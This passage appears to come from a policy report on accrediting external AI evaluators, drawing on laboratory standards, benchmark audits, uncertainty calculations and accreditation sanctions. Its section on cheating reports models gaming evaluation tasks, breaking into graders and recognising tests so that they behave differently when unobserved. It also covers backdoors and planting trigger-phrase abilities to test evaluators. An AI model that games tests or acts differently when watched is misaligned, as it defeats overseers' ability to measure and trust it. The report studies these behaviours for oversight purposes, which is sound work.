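The other approach is to reduce evaluators' incentive to soften their findings. Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. A contribution of 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI would raise roughly $10 million to $50 million from each leading developer, on their 2025 figures. Anthropic has endorsed the general idea of pooled payment, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The fund would almost completely solve Calder's income problem, but it would do less to secure access. A developer could still turn away an evaluator that had embarrassed it, unless a law or binding agreement required it to admit whomever the fund chose.

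The length of the engagement also affects impartiality. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter, so evaluators would not have to seek a new invitation after each short pilot. Koivula and Tlaie want evaluators to rotate after a set period, because long relationships create dependence too. The two ideas are compatible if the term is fixed from the start, for example at three years with no renewal. The evaluator would then have no next contract to protect, though its staff might still be thinking about their next job.

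## Judging whether an evaluator's tests are sound

An impartial evaluator can still misjudge a model's abilities. Calder, the hypothetical evaluator, might fix the problems in its contracts and finances and still use badly written tasks or get poor work out of the model. An accreditor would therefore examine its testing as well. The laboratory standard, ISO/IEC 17025, lists what to examine, but some items have no counterpart in AI yet.

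| Requirement (clause) | In a laboratory that tests kettles | In a test of a model's hacking ability | Whether AI has an equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent staff (6.2) | Technicians authorised for each test | People who can hack, elicit a model's full ability and analyse the results | Yes, but no agreed qualification |
| Traceability (6.5) | A thermometer calibrated, through a chain of others, to the standard unit | A score linked to an agreed unit or reference | No |
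| Validated methods (7.2) | Evidence that the method measures the handle's temperature | Evidence that the tasks measure hacking ability | In part |
| Measurement uncertainty (7.6) | A range around the temperature | A range around the score | For the choice of tasks, but rarely for elicitation |
| Checks on validity (7.7) | Reference samples, repeat tests, comparisons with other laboratories | Repeat runs, models of known ability, comparisons with other evaluators | Repeat runs, and little else |
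| Decision rule (7.8.6) | How far below the limit a kettle must be to pass | How far below the danger threshold a model must be | Evaluators could write one today |

The staff requirement is the easiest to apply. A laboratory must define the competence each job needs, authorise people for particular tasks and keep monitoring them. A degree is weak evidence of skill in elicitation, which people mostly learn on the job and have to relearn with each new model. A practical exercise would be better evidence. For example, the assessor could give Calder's staff old test records containing known cases of cheating and count how many they find.

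### Whether the tasks measure the ability

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to validate any method it developed itself or uses outside the method's intended purpose. This applies to nearly all frontier evaluation. The evaluator has to show that the tasks measure the ability named in its report. Two widely used programming tests illustrate how hard that is.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real open-source software projects. The model writes a fix for each problem, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, with three experts reviewing each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems that were re-examined because the company's o3 model had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers re-examined each one. In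 one problem, the hidden tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, which caused many correct fixes to fail.

That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole set, even if every problem outside the audit was sound. The audit also found that every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, presumably because it had seen them in training. Faulty tests lowered the scores and memorised answers raised them, by unknown amounts, so nobody could simply correct the published figures.

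OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents supervised by humans judged 200 of them broken, while a separate group of software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The best models were by then passing 80.3% of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Some tests were so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass.

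A developer has an interest in discrediting tests that its models fail, but these audits are more believable because OpenAI had built one of the tests and recommended the other. Expert review at the start had not been enough, and the audit of SWE-bench Verified looked only at problems that a model often failed, so it would have missed tests that were too easy to pass. An accreditor should therefore require Calder to read a sample of successes as well as failures, and to repeat the exercise as models improve.

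### The missing unit

A laboratory thermometer is trustworthy partly because it was calibrated against a better thermometer, which was itself calibrated against a better one, and so on up to the national standard. Tests of hacking ability have no standard unit to be calibrated against. A score of 40% means that the model completed 40% of a particular set of tasks, and the same model would score lower on a harder set.

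METR's time horizon comes closest to using a real unit, hours of skilled human work, but skilled people take different amounts of time on the same task. A second laboratory that timed different people on the tasks could get a different horizon for the same model, and there is no reference standard to determine which result is right.

A universal scale for measuring AI seems unlikely. In a draft on AI measurement, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote that it did not believe a single meaningful metric or method could measure all of AI. ISO/IEC 17025 doesn't require one. Where traceability to a standard unit is technically impossible, it allows a laboratory to use another suitable reference, such as a certified reference material or a clearly described method that the parties accept. Engineers measure the hardness of steel this way, by pressing a specified point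 into the metal with a specified force. An evaluator could likewise report a "hacking score by method X, version 3", as long as it didn't compare the result with a score from method Y.

The lack of reference materials is a more practical problem. A chemist can buy a sample with a certified amount of lead and check whether the laboratory finds that amount. An AI evaluator cannot buy the equivalent, which would be a model whose true ability is already known.

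### A worked example

Suppose Calder gives a model 50 hacking tasks and it solves 20, or 40%. The developer has promised extra safeguards if the model's success rate on tasks of this kind reaches 50%, so Calder has to say whether that rate is below 50%.

Another 50 tasks of the same kind would probably have produced a slightly different score. The usual formula for the standard error, which measures this variation, gives √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 50), or 6.9 percentage points. Calder also estimates 5 points of uncertainty from elicitation, because different prompts and tools gave different scores, and 3 points from grading, because its graders sometimes disagreed. Laboratories combine independent uncertainties by adding their squares and taking the square root:

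√(6.9² + 5² + 3²) ≈ 9 points

They then usually multiply by a coverage factor of 2, which gives a range that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. Calder's result is therefore 40% plus or minus 18 points, or roughly 22% to 58%.

Whether 6.9 points is the right figure depends on what Calder wants to claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The simple formula is valid for the wider claim, which matters for judging danger, but gives too wide a range for the narrower one. Even for the wider claim, it is valid only if the 50 tasks resemble a random draw from the hacking tasks people care about. Evaluators often choose tasks because they are available or easy to grade, and no formula corrects for that.

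Clause 7.8.6 requires a laboratory that declares a pass or fail to document its decision rule, taking into account the risk of a wrong answer. Under the most lenient rule, the model passes because its measured rate of 40% is below the 50% limit. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 14% chance that the true rate is 50% or higher. That risk may be tolerable when the possible harm is a slightly overheated kettle handle, but probably not when a model might help attack a power grid.

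A stricter rule adds a safety margin, called a guard band, equal to the full uncertainty. The model passes only if its score plus 18 points is below 50. Calder's model scored 40, and adding 18 gives 58, so Calder can't declare it below the threshold. Calder can't declare it above the threshold either, because 40 minus 18 is only 22. The result is "undecided", and the developer and evaluator should agree before the test what happens in that case. Otherwise, the developer will be tempted to treat "undecided" as permission to release.

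Even with an unlimited number of tasks, the model would not pass. The 6.9 points would disappear, but elicitation and grading would still leave an uncertainty of about 12 points at coverage factor 2, so the model would reach 52. For the model to pass, Calder would have to improve its elicitation or grading.

### Why elicitation doesn't fit the sum

The calculation treats the 5 points for elicitation as equally likely to raise or lower the score. But weak elicitation mostly lowers the score, because a poor prompt or a missing tool hides an ability that the model has. An evaluator can overestimate a model by adjusting its prompts to the tasks it will score, but an evaluator short of time is much more likely to underestimate the model.

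If Calder thinks it missed between 0 and 10 points, with every value equally likely, it should first raise its estimate by the average of 5 points, to 45%, and then include only the remaining spread of about 3 points in the sum. The range becomes 29% to 61%. The model still passes under the lenient rule, but the chance that it is really at or above the threshold has roughly doubled, to 27%. The original sum made the model seem safer than Calder's own beliefs implied, even though it looked cautious because it included elicitation.

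Calder also has no good way to know that 10 points is the most it could have missed. If two teams use weak methods, they will get similar scores, and the small difference will make the results look precise.

This happened with ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games and are scored on how efficiently they play compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness, the software that connects a model to the test, discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of the record once it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The same 25-point shortfall in Calder's test would put the true figure at 65%, above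 the 22% to 58% range.

OpenAI ran that comparison itself and benefits from the higher score, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, later found a large effect too. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for Astra on games that developers can't freely inspect. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000, so an evaluator's spending is poor evidence of good elicitation.

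Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the other harness to measure what a model can do with the tools its developer designed for it. The higher score is usually more relevant for judging danger, because an attacker will use the more effective setup. The report has to name the harness beside the score. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses.

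An accreditor could require Calder to try several setups, including the one the developer recommends, and to continue until more effort stops raising the score. Calder should then report that the model solved "at least" 40% with the methods used, and state separately that better elicitation might raise the score, rather than including that possibility in the margin of error.

### Models that cheat or recognise the test

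A confidence interval can also leave out the effect of the scoring rule, as it did in METR's time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's standard method gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. The two estimates that METR got by treating the cheating differently both fell outside that interval. The interval covered ordinary variation in the results, but changing the scoring rule could multiply the estimate by more than 20.

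Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a capable model. METR therefore relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. This was a reasonable expert judgement, but not the measurement METR had set out to make.

An assessor who checked only whether METR had followed its written method would have approved METR's 11.3-hour figure. ISO/IEC 17025 also requires a laboratory to identify every significant source of uncertainty. An AI evaluator should list its scoring rule as one of these sources and include the results under any other defensible rule.

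The right rule for handling cheating also depends on the claim being tested. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented. A model that steals the answer to a programming task hasn't shown that it can program. But if it breaks into the grading system to steal the answer, it has shown some ability to hack, and an evaluator of hacking ability shouldn't discard that evidence by simply marking the task as failed.

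Unlike a kettle, a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment. NPR reported that Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to test how they act when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that present models don't game their tasks for long-term goals. But he also finds it very difficult to generalise from test settings to others.

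Nobody can yet quantify how much a model's behaviour in tests differs from its behaviour when unobserved. Good behaviour in tests may also become harder to interpret. METR says it could worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. For now, an accreditor could accept claims about what a model did in a test, but should refuse to cover claims about how it behaves unobserved.

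### What the evaluator's access allows

An evaluator needs more than chat access to look for a model's hidden abilities. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, which combine access to the model, information about it and time. The last column of the table adds what an accreditor should still not accept.

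| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the result can support | What it still can't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Query the model, including versions without safety training, and read its reasoning | The model did this under these conditions | The model lacks the ability |
| AL2, grey-box | Also retrain the model on chosen data and see the probabilities behind its answers | A better estimate of the most the model can do | The model isn't hiding anything |
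| AL3, white-box | Also inspect and change the model's internal states | A more thorough search for hidden abilities | Proof that none exist |

At AL1, the result depends heavily on which questions the evaluator thinks of, because nobody can try them all. Questions alone have also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. Briefly retraining the model on relevant examples can bring out an ability that prompts don't reach. Seeing the probabilities behind an answer reduces random variation, because the evaluator no longer has to estimate them from repeated attempts. In Calder's case, that would give a steadier score on each of the 50 tasks, but it would not make up for having only 50.

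METR could question a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI called "railfree" and read its raw reasoning. This matches the model access at AL1, one of three proposed levels of access for evaluators. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, which is too short for AL1 regardless of its other access, because all three levels assume at least 20. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, though Goodfire's work inside OpenAI may have changed that. The proposed levels are based on public information. Deeper access also creates security risks, because an evaluator could leak or reconstruct parts of the model.

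The levels would still be useful in a scope of accreditation. The scope could state, for example, that Calder is competent to estimate the upper limit of a model's hacking ability if the developer gives Calder at least AL2. If a developer offered only AL1, Calder could run the test and report the score, but would have to drop the claim about the upper limit.

### Guidance an accreditor could use

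An accreditor needs criteria that it can check, and governments have begun to write some. On 30 January 2026, NIST published a draft, AI 800-2, of voluntary practices for automated tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed NIST to research on the reliability of AI agents, because average accuracy can conceal how unreliable an agent is. For example, two models can both average 40% even if one solves the same tasks every time and the other solves different tasks on each attempt.

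The more detailed guidance for outside evaluators came in July from a group of government institutes and agencies representing nine countries and the EU. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* builds on the NIST draft. Several of its recommendations would make good accreditation criteria because they leave records behind:

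- The evaluator defines in advance what it wants to measure and what the test leaves out.
- It adjusts its prompts and settings on one set of tasks and scores the model on another that it hasn't looked at.
- It checks the decisions of any AI grader against human judgements on a representative sample.
- It keeps full logs, with the versions of the model and test code and the settings used.
- It searches the logs for cheating and for signs that the model recognised the test, and reports any such signs with the results.

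The rule about separate tasks means an evaluator needs many more of them. As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests starting with 70–80% of the tasks for adjustment and 20–30% for the final score. If Calder had only 50 tasks, 10 to 15 would remain for the final score, and the standard error would rise from 6.9 points to somewhere between 13 and 15. To keep 50 for the final score, it would need about 170 to 250. An assessor should care more about whether the final set is large enough and really was kept apart than about the exact split.

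AI graders need separate attention because evaluators use them to read more answers than people could. *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*, a joint bulletin from the British and German accreditation bodies, UKAS and DAkkS, explains how the existing standards apply. It says that an accredited body must validate any AI system it uses in evaluation and tell its accreditor when it adopts one, and that the body may not delegate the final decision on conformity to AI. A language model could therefore grade Calder's 50 tasks, but a competent person would have to decide whether the tested model was below the threshold.

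The main weakness of the July guidance is its narrow scope. It doesn't cover building new tests, interpreting results, attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, or tests of how a model tends to behave. It also leaves most problems specific to AI agents to other documents, though many of its practices apply to agents too. METR's time horizons and Calder's hacking tasks both involve agents. An accreditor could use the guidance today for automated question sets, but would need more criteria for the tests that people worry about most.

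### Comparing evaluators with each other

Laboratories compare their results with those of other laboratories through proficiency testing. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories, which measure it without seeing one another's results. The organiser then compares the answers. ISO/IEC 17025 calls for laboratories to take part where suitable schemes exist.

Governments have only started this work for frontier AI. In November 2024 the International Network, under its earlier name, ran a pilot in which American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The tests covered academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. The pilot was meant to work out problems of method and didn't grade the institutes. Members continued the work in San Diego in December 2025 and reached a preliminary consensus on automated evaluation, according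 to NIST (2026).

A NIST programme launched this year could supply some of the missing material. It tests models on data they haven't seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. An organiser could use a similar protected set of data to examine evaluators instead.

Suppose eight evaluators, including Calder, receive the same frozen model, secret tasks and computing budget. The organiser believes a competent evaluator should get about 55%, give or take 5 points. Proficiency schemes commonly express each result as a z-score, which is the distance from the expected value divided by the allowed spread. By the usual convention, a z-score within 2 of zero is satisfactory, and a laboratory must investigate if its score is 3 or more from zero in either direction. Calder's 40% gives (40 − 55)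 ÷ 5, or −3, so Calder would have to find out what it had missed.

The organiser needs a way to arrive at the 55%. If it averaged all eight evaluators' results and they all had the same weak harness, Calder's 40% might look excellent. On ARC-AGI-3, a group of laboratories using only the Standard harness could have agreed closely on 62.7% for Astra without suspecting that another harness gave 99.9%.

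A better design might be to hide an ability in a model and see which evaluators find it. The organiser could train the model to solve certain tasks only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. This would be the closest equivalent to a chemist's certified sample. A planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one that arises naturally, so success would not prove that an evaluator can find every hidden ability. Failure would still be useful information for anyone deciding whether to rely on that evaluator's report.

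### Whether accreditation would freeze poor methods

Accreditation takes months, and AI tests can go out of date just as fast. Critics can reasonably object that evaluators would keep using a test because it was accredited, even after better ones appeared. For example, OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February and later withdrew the recommendation. An accreditor that had approved that specific test in the spring would have endorsed a set of tasks of which nearly a third were broken.

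The usual answer is a flexible scope, which accreditation bodies already grant to some medical and food laboratories. The accreditor approves a field of work and the laboratory's procedure for validating methods in that field. The laboratory can then add or change methods without a new application, provided it follows the procedure and keeps an up-to-date list of its methods. Calder's scope might read "automated tests of hacking ability in isolated computer systems". Calder could replace its 50 tasks next month, but could not start running biology tests.

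Before using new tasks, Calder would have to show that skilled people can solve them, that the grading accepts different correct solutions, and that the model hasn't already seen the answers. It would also have to show how much the score changes with another harness. NIST (2026) has drafted a framework, AI 200-2, for organisations that build their own evaluations, with comments due by 6 October. Assessors may eventually be able to compare procedures like Calder's with it.

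A flexible scope shifts a lot of trust to the evaluator. A food laboratory that changes its method can check the new one against certified samples, whereas Calder would mostly rely on its own judgement about its own tasks. A new evaluator should therefore start with a fixed scope for one or two tests. The accreditor could widen the scope after examining several of the evaluator's validations. At least one should be a case where the evaluator rejected its own test, because an evaluator that has never done so probably isn't checking carefully.

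## Surveillance, reassessment and withdrawal

Once an accreditor has approved Calder, the hypothetical evaluator, for a test of hacking ability, the approval becomes less reliable over time. Staff leave, models become too capable for the tasks, and the largest client may begin to press for milder reports. ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, sets the minimum checking that must follow approval. ISO confirmed the current edition (ISO, 2017) in 2023.

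### From the first visit to the next full assessment

Calder first signs a legally enforceable agreement to give assessors access to its staff, equipment and records, let them watch a real test on request, and report significant changes, such as a new owner, without delay. Where it works on a client's site, it also needs a contract clause obliging the client to let the assessors in. An AI evaluator might struggle to get such a clause, since OpenAI insists on approving even the staff Transluce sends.

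The assessors study Calder's documents, interview its people and examine a sample of its work. At the closing meeting they report any nonconformities (failures to meet a requirement) in writing, and the accreditor sets deadlines. Calder has to work out how far each fault extends and what caused it, then describe how it will fix it. The accreditor must judge whether that response is good enough. It may also ask for proof that the fix works or return to check, but it can close a finding on the written response alone.

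Someone who took no part in the assessment decides whether to grant accreditation. Granting it starts a cycle of at most five years, during which the accreditor must assess a sample of the scope at least every two years. On-site visits must also be no more than two years apart, unless the accreditor can justify another method, such as a remote assessment. Before the cycle ends, the accreditor reassesses the evaluator against every requirement and makes a new decision on accreditation.

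Accreditors may visit more often, and they must consider risk and the body's past performance when planning visits. They may also make an extraordinary visit after a complaint, a change at the body or anything else that puts its competence in doubt. ISO/IEC 17011 permits unannounced visits but doesn't require them.

IAS's *Chapter 3 Accreditation* (2024), training material from an American accreditation body, notes that the 2017 edition dropped an earlier suggestion about when to make the first visit after the initial assessment. An evaluator accredited in November 2024, when government institutes were piloting joint tests on Llama 3.1, might therefore have waited until November 2026 for its first check, which is a long gap for AI.

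A developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has an audit every year and a full one every three years, while the accreditor may leave two years between visits to the certifier. Witnessing rules also differ between certifiers and laboratories. IAF's *Witnessing Activities for the Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies* (2019) is mandatory for accreditors of management systems certifiers. For laboratories, ISO/IEC 17011 calls for witnessing "where appropriate or applicable" and requires the accreditor to justify leaving it out. Yearly visits, with a witnessed test at each, seem a sensible minimum for AI evaluators.

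### Suspension, reduction and withdrawal

ISO/IEC 17011 mostly leaves each accreditor to decide when to suspend an accredited body, reduce its scope or withdraw its accreditation, but the accreditor must start the withdrawal process if there is evidence of fraud, deliberately false information or concealment. ANAB's *Termination or Withdrawal Due to Fraud, Concealment, False Information* treats deliberate violation of its requirements the same way.

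UKAS's *Sanctions* explains how the British accreditor handles suspension and withdrawal. UKAS suspends a body when it can no longer meet the standard and there is "a significant probability of invalid work being performed". It also suspends bodies that don't pay their fees, and a body can ask to be suspended, for instance after key technical staff leave. Suspension normally lasts up to three months, or up to nine in exceptional cases. UKAS generally withdraws accreditation if the body fails to solve the problem properly or in time, or if its senior managers lack integrity. The body must then apply again from the beginning.

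Either sanction can cover all or part of the accredited scope, so an AI evaluator that lost its only biologist could keep its accreditation for hacking tests.

Reports that a body issued before the sanction stay valid unless they turn out to be wrong, in which case the sanctioned body itself has to contact the clients. This arrangement is weak if UKAS has just concluded that invalid work was likely. By the time an accreditor suspended Calder, a developer might have released two models based on Calder's reports. An AI accreditor should ask a suspended evaluator to list every report it has issued since its last satisfactory visit, and should have another evaluator repeat a sample of the tests.

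### How often UKAS imposes sanctions

The quarterly counts in UKAS's *Sanctions* go back to 2020. Added up by year, they come to:

| Year | Imposed total suspensions | Imposed total withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 15 | 7 |
| 2021 | 13 | 7 |
| 2022 | 39 | 12 |
| 2023 | 36 | 16 |
| 2024 | 29 | 15 |
| 2025 | 21 | 25 |
| 2026, to September | 35 | 12 |

Certification bodies accounted for only nine of the 94 withdrawals. Medical laboratories made up 13 of the 19 suspensions between April and June 2026. A rule change or an inspection drive seems a more likely cause than 13 laboratories getting worse at once. The pandemic may also have contributed to the low numbers in 2020 and 2021, when assessors could make fewer visits.

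The counts cover only sanctions that UKAS imposed on a body's whole scope, not partial sanctions, voluntary suspensions or resignations. A body that expects to lose its accreditation can therefore stay out of the figures by resigning first. UKAS lists organisations that resigned in the past 12 months alongside those whose accreditation it withdrew, but an organisation may resign because it is in trouble or just because its business has changed.

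The counts also don't give a rate, because UKAS doesn't publish the number of accredited organisations beside them. The 25 withdrawals in 2025 would be 2.5% of 1,000 organisations or 0.8% of 3,000. A search found no comparable series from ANAB or from A2LA, another American accreditation body. Outsiders therefore can't compare accreditors or tell whether one has become stricter.

Outsiders don't learn why an accreditation was suspended or withdrawn. ISO/IEC 17011 requires accreditors to publish the dates and scope of a suspension or withdrawal, but treats most other information from an assessment as confidential. UKAS says it can't explain a sanction publicly because of its confidentiality agreements, which let assessments take place "in an open environment". If UKAS suspended an AI evaluator, readers of that evaluator's reports wouldn't know whether a statistician had resigned or somebody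 had altered a score.

### What UKAS missed before and after Grenfell

The argument for confidentiality is that laboratories will be frank with an accreditor that keeps their secrets. UKAS's reliance on that frankness was heavily criticised after the fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people in June 2017. UKAS had accredited two of the organisations that tested or certified products used on the tower. The British Board of Agrément (BBA) had certified the cladding panels, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that the external walls did not adequately resist the spread of fire. The Building Research Establishment (BRE) had fire-tested a brand of insulation used in small amounts on the building.

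The Inquiry's Phase 2 report (September 2024) found UKAS "too lenient" in assessing the BBA, according to BMTA's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry report learnings for the TIC sector* (2024), a summary by a trade association for testing firms. UKAS also broke its own policy of watching BRE carry out a live test every four years, and it relied heavily on accredited organisations to identify and report their own weaknesses. BMTA adds that long-standing flaws in UKAS's assessments of the BBA and BRE persisted even after the fire.

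The Independent reported evidence that UKAS assessors had repeatedly identified problem areas in BRE's work since 2005. Lorraine Turner, UKAS's accreditation director, told the Inquiry it "appears to be the case" that a 2021 report on BRE suggested the firm hadn't learned from the past. Repeated findings over sixteen years suggest a weakness in any system that closes each finding when the laboratory promises to improve.

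UKAS did not know that a key BRE cladding test had been withdrawn until the trade press reported it, according to Inside Housing's *Testing regulator wrote ‘damning’ report of BRE after Grenfell Inquiry revelations*. UKAS then wrote what the article calls a "fairly damning" report on BRE.

UKAS welcomed the Phase 2 report and said it had already applied important lessons from the fire to its assessments. Confidentiality makes that claim hard for outsiders to check. The government now publishes an annual account of its own response, most recently the Ministry of Housing, Communities & Local Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (2026).

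Every accreditor depends on self-reporting, because its assessors see only a few days of a laboratory's work each year. ISO/IEC 17011 requires accredited bodies to report significant changes, but most of its examples concern matters such as ownership, key staff and premises. An AI accreditor should also require evaluators to report withdrawn and corrected results within a few days, and should check news and complaints for any that go unreported.

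### Repeating the inspection of American hospitals

The US government checks hospital accreditors more directly. Hospitals can qualify for payment from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, by passing a private accreditor's inspection. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) then sends state inspectors to a sample of these hospitals. These second inspections, called validation surveys, are supposed to happen within 60 days of the first, according to Plunkett's *2020 Report to Congress*.

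CMS compares the results by calculating a disparity rate. In the example in the federal regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the state finds serious deficiencies at 60 of 200 facilities. The accreditor had found comparable deficiencies at only 22 of those 60. The disparity rate is the number it missed divided by the number of facilities in the sample:

(60 − 22) ÷ 200 = 19%

The accreditor missed serious problems at 38 of the 60 facilities that had them, or 63%, so this rate understates how often it failed to detect them. The rate would also fall if the sample contained more hospitals without serious problems, even if the accreditor still missed the same share of those with them.

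In its comment on CMS's reforms, NCHR, an American health research group, could cite no values more recent than 46% for hospitals and 57% for psychiatric hospitals. The formula implies that state inspectors found serious deficiencies in at least 46% of the hospitals they visited. Newer figures are hard to find because CMS reports slowly. Its *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), which covers accreditors' work in fiscal year 2021, was posted in September 2025.

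Accreditors have fair grounds to dispute the rate. A hospital can change in 60 days, and two competent inspectors can disagree about how serious a fault is. The formula also treats the state's findings as correct and gives an accreditor no credit for serious faults that only its own inspectors noticed. But these objections don't explain all of the gap. Plunkett reported that many of the missed deficiencies concern fire safety and the building itself. A missing fire door, for example, was probably already missing at the first visit.

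In June 2026, CMS adopted *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations* (2026), a rule that takes effect on 16 June 2027. According to Credentialing Resource Center's *CMS issues final rule to enhance AO oversight*, CMS will score accreditors by observing their surveys directly, and any with an unacceptable score will have 10 business days to submit a corrective plan, which the public can see. Accreditors will also have to survey hospitals unannounced. The rule also aims to prevent conflicts of interest at accreditors that sell consulting services, a practice NCHR had criticised.

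Direct observation removes the 60-day gap and lets officials see why an inspector missed something. But inspectors will probably be more careful than usual when they know officials are watching. Repeat visits show what inspectors miss on an ordinary day, which is valuable information that CMS would lose if it relied on observation alone.

AI evaluators should be easier to check by repeating their work than hospital inspectors. If the developer keeps a frozen copy of the model and its safeguards, a second evaluator can test exactly what the first one tested, even a year later. The two may still disagree about elicitation, but a change in the model can't explain any difference in their results.

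### How the FCC removed laboratories quickly

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has been far more decisive than UKAS or CMS, though about a different kind of fault. Electronic devices need testing by an FCC-recognised laboratory before anyone can sell them in the United States. In 2025 the commission decided to stop recognising laboratories that a foreign adversary owns, controls or directs. *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (FCC, 2025) requires every laboratory to certify that it complies and to report any shareholder with 5% or more. The FCC can withdraw recognition for either a false certificate or a prohibited stake of 10% or more.

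On 8 September 2025 the FCC began proceedings against seven laboratories. The FCC's *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026) describes the case of one of them, TUV Rheinland/CCIC (Ningbo), a joint venture between a German testing group and a Chinese state-owned company. The laboratory replied in October that the German group controlled it, and sent its articles of association, which stated that the Chinese company had contributed 49% of the capital and appointed two of the five directors. The commission opened a formal proceeding on 24 October and gave the laboratory 35 days to respond.

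The laboratory then argued that its testing record was clean and that the FCC should make an exception where a shareholder has no actual control. It also asked which security risks remained so that it could address them. The FCC withdrew recognition on 12 February 2026, with immediate effect. This was just over five months after the first notice, whereas OSHA once took eight years to refuse a renewal.

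The FCC had to establish who owned the Ningbo laboratory, and it did so from the laboratory's own documents. It did not have to show that the laboratory had falsified or botched a test. *FCC Removes Chinese Lab From Device Testing Program Over State-Owned Stake* (D'Attaray, 2026) reported that on 13 November the FCC removed a laboratory in Shenzhen over a 15% state-owned stake, although the Swiss testing company SGS owned the other 85% through a subsidiary and appointed seven of the ten directors.

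Several laboratories objected that state ownership didn't make them a threat. A state-owned laboratory in Chongqing argued that meeting international standards should count in its favour, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Testing Labs Oppose FCC Decertification*. A drawback of the rule is that it removes competent laboratories along with compromised ones. The 23 laboratories the FCC had turned away by June 2026 are therefore not evidence of how often laboratories cheat.

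The commission has brought at least one case about cheating. FCC's *In Latest ‘Bad Labs’ Move, Chairman Carr Announces Enforcement Action* (2026) says officials found 33 device registrations that had apparently relied on copied test reports, often for different products. The laboratory, SLG-CPC in Dongguan, admitted submitting falsified reports and blamed poor review by its staff. Officials could compare the reports because applicants send them to the FCC. Under AB 1405, California won't routinely receive AI auditors' reports to compare.

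An AI regulator could write rules that are as easy to enforce as the FCC's. It might bar any developer from owning 10% of an evaluator, or refuse to recognise evaluators whose contracts let developers remove findings at will. Inspectors could prove a breach from a share register or a contract, without proving that a report was biased. Such rules would sometimes exclude an honest evaluator with a passive shareholder. They would also miss Calder's director, who broke no rule when he chose the milder summary.

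### Why accreditors rarely withdraw accreditation

Withdrawals may be rare because most accredited bodies do good work or correct faults before a sanction becomes necessary. They may also be rare because accreditors lose fees when they expel a laboratory, and because a suspension harms the laboratory's clients, some of whom may need an accredited report by a certain date. If no other laboratory can do the test, withdrawing accreditation may leave the public without any test.

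The FCC's record suggests that how quickly a regulator can remove laboratories depends on whether others can replace them. It removed individual laboratories with immediate effect while many others remained available. On 29 October 2026 it voted to bar all laboratories in China, but only from December 2028. According to its chairman's figures, reported in The Straits Times' *US agency votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics*, 82% of electronics were tested in China in 2025 and about 4% in the United States. A faster ban would have left manufacturers with few laboratories to test their products.

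AI evaluation would have the same problem on a smaller scale. If only two evaluators can test properly for biological risks, an accreditor will hesitate to suspend either, and both will know it. Recognising a second and third evaluator for each important test would therefore do more to keep evaluators disciplined than stricter suspension rules would.

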